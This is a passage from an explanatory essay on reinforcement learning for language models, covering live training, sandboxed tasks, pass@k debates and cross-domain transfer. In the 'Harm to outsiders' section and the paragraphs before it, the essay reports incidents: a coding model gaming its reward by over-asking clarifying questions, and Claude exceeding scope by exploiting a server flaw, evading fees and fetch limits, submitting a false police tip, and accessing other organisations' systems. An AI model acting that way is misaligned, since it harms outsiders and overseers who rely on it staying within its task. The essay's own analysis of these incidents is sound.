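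Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the model would eventually have edited very little. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues think that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users won't tolerate it. That is plausible for a failure that the user can see within the hour, such as an agent that won't do the work, but users offer little protection against a fault that appears six months later. Silver and Sutton hope that developers can correct bad rewards gradually as people show concern. Cursor's fixes are small examples of this, though in both cases the damage was easy to undo.

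### The costs of practising on real people

Live rewards are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to make progress. One likely reason is that live use has no equivalent of GRPO's 64 attempts at the same bug. Each user's situation comes up once, and the user wants one answer, so it's hard to tell whether a high reward came from a good response or an easy request.

Detecting a small improvement from real use takes a lot of data. Suppose the share of Composer's edits that stay in the code rose from 50% to 51.1%, a relative gain of about 2.28%. An A/B test would need roughly 30,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cursor could presumably collect these very quickly, but a specialist program with 1,000 edits a day would need two months. The biologist in Patel's example, who might correct a model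 a few dozen times a week, could never supply enough corrections. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but that seems realistic only for large ones.

Rewards also arrive more slowly as tasks get longer. At Cursor's published speeds, Tab could be updated 12 to 16 times a day and Composer about five times. An agent that planned product launches and had to wait three months for sales figures could be updated four times a year. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on agents only every few hours or less often as the work gets longer, although each judgment will then cover a complete result. Silver and Sutton see some benefit in delays, such as the trials that even an AI-designed drug must go through, because they may slow AI systems that improve themselves.

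An agent that learns from real use can make mistakes that can't be undone. The 62 failed attempts at the leap-day bug harmed nobody because they happened in a container that engineers could throw away. On a live system, someone would have had to deal with the failures. Trial-and-error learning also requires the model to vary its behavior, so it will sometimes try things that turn out worse. A bad Tab suggestion distracts a programmer only for a moment, but an agent can't take back an email or a payment to the wrong person. Live training is therefore best suited to models that already succeed most of the time, on tasks where people can easily reverse a mistake.

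Learning from real use also puts privacy at risk. The interactions that Cursor learns from can contain unreleased code, passwords and customers' names. An update makes text that earned a reward more likely, so in principle a model could learn one company's private details and reproduce them for another. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss how Cursor guards against this. Reed points out that AI companies will also have to persuade customers to share data, and suggests that the AI companies might then enter those customers' industries themselves. A business aware of this risk might charge a lot for its data or refuse to share it.

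### Harm to outsiders

Cursor's users chose the product and can inspect its edits, but an agent on the open internet also affects people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

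In one incident, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

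Anthropic found these cases in evaluations and internal use, not in training on live sites. But inventing tasks for random web pages is an obvious way to train agents on the live web, and training would involve far more attempts, many of them by less reliable versions of the model.

In a harsher test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An office agent with its safeguards on would presumably cause trouble much less often. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber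 tests.

Supposedly closed settings can also expose real systems to harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, and found no other case as severe. This is fairly good evidence that serious harm from Anthropic's closed environments is rare, although Anthropic relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first scan.

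Cutting off agents' internet access during evaluations protects outsiders, but customers still want agents that use real websites. Unless testers have a good substitute for the live web, some failures they might have caught there will now first appear when customers use the agents.

### Rebuilding real tasks in a sandbox

A lab can get part of the value of real use by recording tasks that users set and rebuilding them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software involved. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow search page, corrects it twice and keeps the third version. With permission, the lab could restore the project to its state before the request, remove passwords and names, replace outside services with local copies, and write tests based on the version the programmer kept. The model could then attempt the task 64 times without taking up anyone's time.

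Training tasks made from pull requests already work much like this, because a repository's history is a record of real work. Usage logs would add requests that never reach a public repository, in users' own words and in proportion to how often people make them. But a company would still be tempted to keep only the requests that a program can grade.

Cursor has built the kind of sandbox this would need. According to a conference summary by AI Engineer, its training system runs the agent's tools on separate servers, in a workspace like the editor's and with the same tool formats and responses as the product. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the setting must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because a model can sometimes detect a fake one.

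However, a log records only one course of events. If the model tries a design that the programmer never saw, tests can show whether the search page is faster, but not whether the programmer would have liked the result. The company has to guess, perhaps with a simulated user. A sales campaign is judged by how customers react, so an agent learning from a log of last year's campaign would face the same problem that Reed described.

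## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring out what human text taught?

Everyone discussed so far assumes that practice improves a model, but they rarely say what the improvement consists of. Reinforcement learning might only make a model more reliable at things it already learned from text. In that case, environments can only bring the model closer to a limit set by the text. If practice adds new abilities, environments could keep improving models after useful text runs out.

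### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks. For a task with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1−p)^k. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) tries to fix ten bugs, and compare three things that training might do to it:

| | Pass rates on the ten bugs | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
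|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% on eight, 0% on two | 4% | 79.5% |
| Training sharpens | 60% on the same eight, 0% on two | 48% | 80% |
| Training narrows | 60% on seven of the eight, 0% on three | 42% | 70% |
| Training widens | 60% on nine, 0% on one | 54% | 90% |

A user who asks for one fix would be twelve times as likely to get a working one from the sharpened model as from the base model, though both models can fix the same bugs.

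Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models got up to 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem, coding task or question about an image. With one attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models they started from. The base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

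On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a batch of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it along the way:

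| Training steps | Practised problems: pass@1 | Practised problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues interpret this as the model's range shrinking as its average score rises. But most of the narrowing came later in the run. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one. In the next 300, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by more than four. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from overfitting to a small set of problems, as happened with the CoinRun agents that memorised their 100 levels.

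They attribute the ceiling to the number of possible outputs in language, which is far too large to explore at random. A program can learn a board game from scratch because random moves sometimes win. Random tokens almost never solve an equation, so a language model has to try outputs close to what it learned in pretraining, and the rewards then train it to stay close.

### When many attempts mislead

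Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time, which hardly affects pass@1. But it would have a 23% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A model that couldn't solve the problem but could narrow the answer to 50 candidates would almost certainly hit it within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses help a base model, whose answers vary a lot, more than a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

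To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing questions that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, they found sound solutions to five of six questions for the base model and four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, and later work has found that grading the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the coding results followed the same pattern and passing a set of unit tests by luck is nearly impossible.

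On long tasks, the pass@k test can mislead in the other direction. Suppose an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will finish about once in a million attempts, so even pass@1,024 will be about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the agent will finish 36% of the time. By the pass@k test, the agent would have gained a new ability, though the base model could already do every step. In a sense, training has both added an ability and brought out existing ones. For agents, making familiar steps reliable may be most of what is needed to complete tasks that no earlier model could.

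### Learning without worked examples

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning, looks like the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the model began to reflect on its work and try alternative approaches during training.

However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already had such "aha moments" before any reinforcement learning. Pretraining text includes many examples of people working through problems and correcting themselves. The small amount of computing used for reinforcement learning also suggests that R1-Zero already had a lot of ability before it. That training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri,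 Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

Imitation seems to be a more dependable way than reinforcement learning to give a small model new abilities. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's written solutions, and it beat its base model no matter how many attempts the two were given. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek found small models gained more from imitating R1 than from the same reinforcement learning.

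### Longer training and harder tasks

Contrary to the sceptics, NVIDIA's ProRL study reported that a model trained for longer found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, NVIDIA trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. The company used several techniques to keep the model's answers varied and the training stable, including a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

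More recent experiments suggest that each side is right about some tasks. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, especially in mathematics, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51%.

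Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers. On one coding problem, for example, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search. The base model may still have been able to use binary search there, since a strategy it chose 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that changing how often it picks each existing strategy can widen or narrow its range at a given number of attempts, so a rise in pass@1,024 doesn't prove that a model has gained a new strategy.

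*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar compromise from controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the tasks thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Sceptics mostly used mathematics and coding benchmarks, and pretraining covers those subjects about as thoroughly as any.

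### Combining skills

Researchers can control exactly what a small model knows before reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to see what the training adds. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They fine-tuned some models on one method and others on a random mixture of both, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models that had seen both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. None of the models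 trained on one method developed the other.

Models can, however, learn to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model first learned separate functions, such as f and g, without ever seeing f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, which it could also do in new settings. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count combining steps as an improvement to an existing strategy, so part of this disagreement is about what counts as new. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine two skills only if the model already has both.

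Practicing skills separately is often not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two kinds of mathematics problem through reinforcement learning mostly failed at problems that required both, and scored near zero when a problem required a new strategy. In *Composition-RL* (2026), by contrast, training on pairs of problems joined into one raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unseen three-part problems from 40% to 69%. This is a reason for people who build environments to make tasks that require several skills at once.

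When a model almost never combines skills successfully, supervised training before reinforcement learning can help. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment with chains of four text operations, such as rotating a word and changing its case. Reinforcement learning alone never got the success rate above 3%. A short period of supervised training on such chains brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens in total.

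Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the same idea on mathematics with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they did the following:

1. They gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find which ones it could barely solve or not solve at all.
2. They picked ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten just out of its reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those 20.
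3. They ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, then measured the model again.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models' average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. A few dozen worked solutions can hardly have taught the models much mathematics directly. The solutions seem to have helped the models solve some hard problems often enough to learn the rest from rewards.

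### What more training buys

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated in October 2025 how quickly reinforcement learning improves a model as companies spend more computing on it. Labs keep most of these figures secret, so Ord worked from charts that OpenAI and others had published, some with the numbers removed from one axis. The estimate goes like this:

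1. On OpenAI's charts for o1, letting the model think 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.
2. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much computing. A later chart, which included o3, showed a similar trend.
3. Each new GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computing as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that this is worth about 1,000 times as much thinking.
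4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so it would take about 1,000,000 times as much computing to match one GPT generation.

This calculation magnifies small errors. If one GPT generation were worth 300 times as much thinking instead of 1,000 times, the final figure would be 90,000. The calculation also depends heavily on a single mathematics competition.

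Ord's point about computing costs is stronger. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount. An xAI chart suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord also attributed most of the early gains from reinforcement learning to models making good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example, which requires more computing every time someone uses the model.

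Khatri and colleagues studied the same question with their own experiments, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the pass rate R after an amount of computing C to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of compute needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model achieves 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore add 41% of the possible gain or only 8%, depending on where it starts. Ord's straight lines presumably come from the middle of such a curve.

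Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But A is a ceiling for one model, one method and one set of problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer answers also raised it, and a larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The main runs all reused the same roughly 53,000 mathematics problems, so they can't show how far new environments would raise the ceiling, which the scarcity argument depends on.

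Cheng and colleagues compared the straight line with the S-curve by training for almost twice as long as the period to which they had fitted both. The scores stayed closer to the straight line when the training used only mathematics problems, but flattened out as the S-curve predicts when some coding problems were added. Doubling the computing is too small a change to settle which curve holds over the increases of thousands of times that concern Ord.

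Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which is too expensive to do with large language models. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score by a roughly fixed amount, which was larger for models pretrained on more human games. Language models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, showed the same pattern in mathematics.

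The chess models also give evidence for both sides of the pass@k dispute. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. For all but the smallest models, pass@16 hardly changed.

### One score for 100,000 tokens

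Reinforcement learning needs so much computing partly because a score contains very little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass or fail therefore gives at most one bit, and less if the result is predictable. The model passed the leap-day task in two of 64 attempts, so each result gives about 0.2 bits. If each rollout runs to 100,000 tokens, the whole group gives about 13 bits for 6.4 million tokens.

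If each token of pretraining text supplied one bit, 6.4 million tokens would supply half a million times as much information as the 64 scores. Ord estimates that pretraining supplies more than ten thousand times as much information per unit of computing. The gap grows with longer tasks, because a rollout ten times as long still produces one score.

But some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in a web page encode incidental details, such as which synonym the writer chose. The 13 bits from the leap-day task are all about which of the model's own attempts worked, information that no existing text contains. This is probably why R1-Zero could improve so much with under 4% of the computing used for pretraining.

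Developers can also use more than one score. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), having a second model judge each step gives more guidance than scoring only the final result, but takes more computing. An environment produces a lot of information that the score leaves out. When a command fails, for example, the error message may show exactly what went wrong. The model can use that message in the same attempt, but basic GRPO updates the model using only the final pass or fail.

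### Complements, for now

A lab that ran short of human text could make up for it with more practice in environments, but only to a limited extent. Shen and colleagues could trade pretraining against reinforcement learning within a given budget, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% to 28% over the range where they compared model sizes. But most of the experiments suggest that text and environments are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Chess models trained on more human games gained more from each increase in practice, and the arithmetic models did far better when trained on two methods instead of one. So a lab with better text should want more environments, and a shortage of either would reduce the benefit of the other.

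The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found applies to a single round of training. Once a model has found a rare solution, the next model can learn from its successful attempts, so the next round starts from a higher level of ability. Reflection used an earlier version of Beam to write examples in this way. None of these experiments repeats the cycle for long without a stronger teacher, so they can't show whether it would take a model far beyond what people have written.

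It is also unclear how much of this holds for the largest models. The pass@k experiments mostly used models with at most 32 billion parameters, a few hundred steps of training and problems that need a single answer. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and many turns of interaction with an environment might change the results. The calculation with 20 steps is a reason to expect this for agents.

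Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), one of the few published results from a large developer, reports that pass@1 and pass@16 both rise steadily with more reinforcement learning, and that accuracy also rises on tasks absent from the training. Meta, which was promoting the model, takes this as a sign that training had not made the model's reasoning less diverse. But the pass@16 figures are for tasks the model practised, and in Yue and colleagues' experiments the base models often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

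A lab could test this directly by giving a frontier model 1,024 attempts at each of 500 long agent tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. This would cost about $7.7 million at Mechanize's estimate of $7.50 per attempt, which is more than most university groups can afford but small compared with what a leading lab spends on training.

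## What controlled experiments show about transfer

Patel calls the amount of transfer an empirical question, and researchers have run many experiments on it. Most of these experiments use fairly small open models, because outsiders can't retrain a frontier model with part of its reinforcement learning left out.

The results range from large gains to outright harm. Much of the spread comes from how different the test tasks are from the practised ones, so it helps to sort the experiments by distance, on a ladder with four rungs:

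| Rung | What differs from training | Example for a model that has practised fixing date libraries |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | The details, rules or difficulty of the task | A harder bug in another date library |
| New tools or websites | The programs and commands the model works with | A similar bug in a project with unfamiliar build tools |
| New domain | The subject and the main skills | Questions about a company's accounts |
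| No checkable answer | Whether a program can score the result | Advice on whether to keep maintaining the library |

The rungs are unevenly spaced, and some experiments fall between two of them.

### New instances

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model had to combine four card values to make 24. The other was following directions through city streets. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter model and used the same amount of computing. The researchers then changed something and tested again:

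| Change after training | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13, not 10 | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| The same, with pictures of the cards | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| "Left" and "right" replace compass directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| The same, with street photographs | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards replace black ones | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
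| Cities worldwide replace New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

(The two rows about direction words count correct steps, not completed routes.)

Reinforcement learning improved results on every variant and supervised fine-tuning worsened them, though the three-point gain from reinforcement learning in the card game was small. The fine-tuned model probably fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because it had learned to reply "northeast" and kept doing so when only "left" or "right" would count. Reinforcement learning also transferred better when the model could revise its answers. With up to ten rounds of checking per problem, it gained 6.0 points under the new card values, compared with 0.5 points with one round. The choice of training examples may explain part of the gap between the two methods, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow that gap by filtering the fine-tuning data.

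Training on easy tasks can also improve an agent's performance on harder ones in the same environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on the easier tasks in WebShop, an imitation online shop, and its success rate on the harder ones rose from 17% to 78%. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the same procedure raised it from 21% to 90%. The gain was much smaller on hard trivia questions answered with a search engine, from 10% to 21%.

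### New tools and websites

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's models, contains the most relevant comparison from a large developer. The company assembled about 85,000 agent tasks for reinforcement learning. Most involved coding or web search, but 4,417 (about 5%) came from 1,827 environments that a model had written.

An agent built these much as other automatic systems do. It filled a database with data about things like hotels and restaurants, wrote functions to search it, and made each task harder step by step. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with a limit on meal spending that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The remaining tasks were still hard. On a sample of 50, GPT-5 solved 62% at the first attempt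 and DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2-Exp, solved 12%.

DeepSeek then trained a fine-tuned version of V3.2 with reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone and tested it on three outside benchmarks. In one, the agent serves customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the other two, it operates various programs through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol. Scores rose substantially on all three. V3.2-Exp had received reinforcement learning only in coding and search environments, and that training did not improve its scores on these benchmarks.

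Planning a trip and rebooking a flight use different tools, but both require an agent to look up records, call functions and satisfy a list of conditions. Coding has less in common with customer service, and practice at it didn't carry over. These results support Amodei's idea that an invented environment can teach something useful outside it, but they also suggest that a lab can't get office skills just by adding more coding tasks. The comparison is imperfect because V3.2-Exp was a separately trained model, and DeepSeek doesn't say whether the two training runs used the same amount of computing.

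In computer use, gains were also smaller on tasks less like those used in training. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 94 imitation web applications, and added 16 real desktop programs. They trained two Qwen models on about 11,000 tasks in these environments. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger one's from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, whose websites were absent from the training, the scores rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and from 54.0% to 56.0%. The gain on WebArena was about half the gain on OSWorld-Verified for the smaller model, and about a fifth for the larger one. Wang and colleagues also prepared more than 3,000 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a supervised warm-up, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement.

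### From one domain to another

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (mostly predicting what code will output). They trained a separate model on each domain and tested every model on all six, first using models with 7 billion parameters and then models with 32 billion.

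Scores in mathematics, coding and science generally rose even when the model was trained on other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and table tasks rose little unless the model was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Almost any further training seems to bring out what the model learned about these subjects in pretraining. Even in mathematics and coding, training on other domains helped much less with AIME problems and recent competitive programming than with simpler benchmarks.

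A model trained on all six sets together usually matched or beat the specialists. It trained on six times as many problems in total as each specialist but no more in any one domain, so learning the other domains didn't interfere with learning that one.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger version of this mixture, covering all six domains, scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles (logic puzzles such as working out who lives in the yellow house). Three models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. But on two benchmarks outside the six domains, the broadly trained model ranked in the middle of the same four models. A 32-billion-parameter version came first on both, though by only 0.2 points on one. Broad training clearly helped with the kinds of task in the mixture, but the evidence that it helped with other tasks is weak.

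Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training a model only on mathematics could improve its other abilities. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, and another by imitation of a larger model's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 27.7% to 53.8%, and on four tests of other reasoning from about 30% to 51%. Imitation did nearly as well in mathematics (49.8%) but reached only 45% on the other reasoning tests, and made the model worse at coding.

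Much of this apparently strong transfer comes from one test, a set of planning questions called ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7% on it, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.4%. Both models trained by imitation reached about 69%, including one that learned from solutions without long reasoning. The base model probably didn't present its answers properly, and any of the three kinds of training would have fixed that. Without ACPBench, the average gain from reinforcement learning on the reasoning tests falls from 21 points to 9.5.

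ACPBench, where the score rose sixfold, has an even larger effect on the researchers' "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain in other domains by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index is about 80% with ACPBench and, by the same formula, about 15% without it. A gain of 9.5 points from mathematics practice is still useful, and it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding for science and coding.

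### Agents in someone else's environment

An agent that changes environments must handle new commands and new kinds of feedback as well as a new subject. Xi and colleagues trained each agent in one of five environments and tested it in the other four. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the search task (SearchQA), TextCraft (a game of making items from recipes) and BabyAI (in which the agent moves around a grid). Agents with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 41 points in their training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Agents with 3 billion parameters gained an average of 51 and 3.3 points, respectively.

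These averages are small, but some individual effects were large, in both directions. Practice with SearchQA raised the larger agent's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained agent had pasted the customer's whole request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the important details. Practice in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the agent had learned to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

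Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found this kind of harm, known as negative transfer, in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta. They trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters, each on one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or SciWorld, which simulates a science laboratory. The starting model already had some skill in all four, so they could measure how training in one environment affected scores in each of the others. Scores fell in all 12 combinations, by an average of just over four points.

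The two studies share a pair of environments, which allows a direct comparison:

| Study and starting model | Train on ALFWorld, test on WebShop | Train on WebShop, test on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, little preparation | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
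| Liu and colleagues, after supervised warm-up | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The same practice helped one model and harmed another. The Qwen and Llama models had different pretraining, and the studies scored WebShop differently, so it's hard to say which difference matters. The Llama model in the third row had also learned WebShop from only 20 steps of reinforcement learning, and a skill that new may be easy to lose. A single figure for how well agent skills transfer therefore describes only one starting model.

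Developers can reduce the damage by adding irrelevant text to what the agent sees, so that it has to pick out what matters. Liu and colleagues did this in about half of the agent's attempts, for example by adding a remark to a household task that the wall is blue. After training on WebShop with the added text, the warmed-up model scored 25.8 on ALFWorld, above both its score before the training and the 17.0 it scored without the added text. The overall score in unfamiliar environments rose whichever environment the model was trained in, though some individual scores fell.

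Training an agent in both environments is a more reliable remedy. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent on WebShop and then on TextCraft, its WebShop score barely fell, from 86.5 to 86.3. Its TextCraft score reached 82.5, compared with 80.9 for an agent trained only on TextCraft, so training on WebShop first added almost nothing to the final score.

### Work without a checkable answer

The closest we have to evidence on this level of transfer is another part of Huan and colleagues' experiment. After training their models on mathematics, they tested them on what they call non-reasoning tasks, which covered questions about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions, and spotting invented claims. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 45.7% to 53.2%, while imitation lowered it to 21.1% in one version and 29.0% in another.

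Most of the gain again came from one test with a very low starting score, answering questions about a passage, which rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The other three rose by an average of four points. All four tests must have right answers, because the researchers reported accuracy, and none involves writing something like a persuasive essay or a sensible business plan. The experiment is therefore good evidence that practising mathematics by reinforcement learning doesn't ruin a model for ordinary conversation, as imitation can, but it provides little evidence about Amodei's claim that models already generalise from checkable work to uncheckable work.

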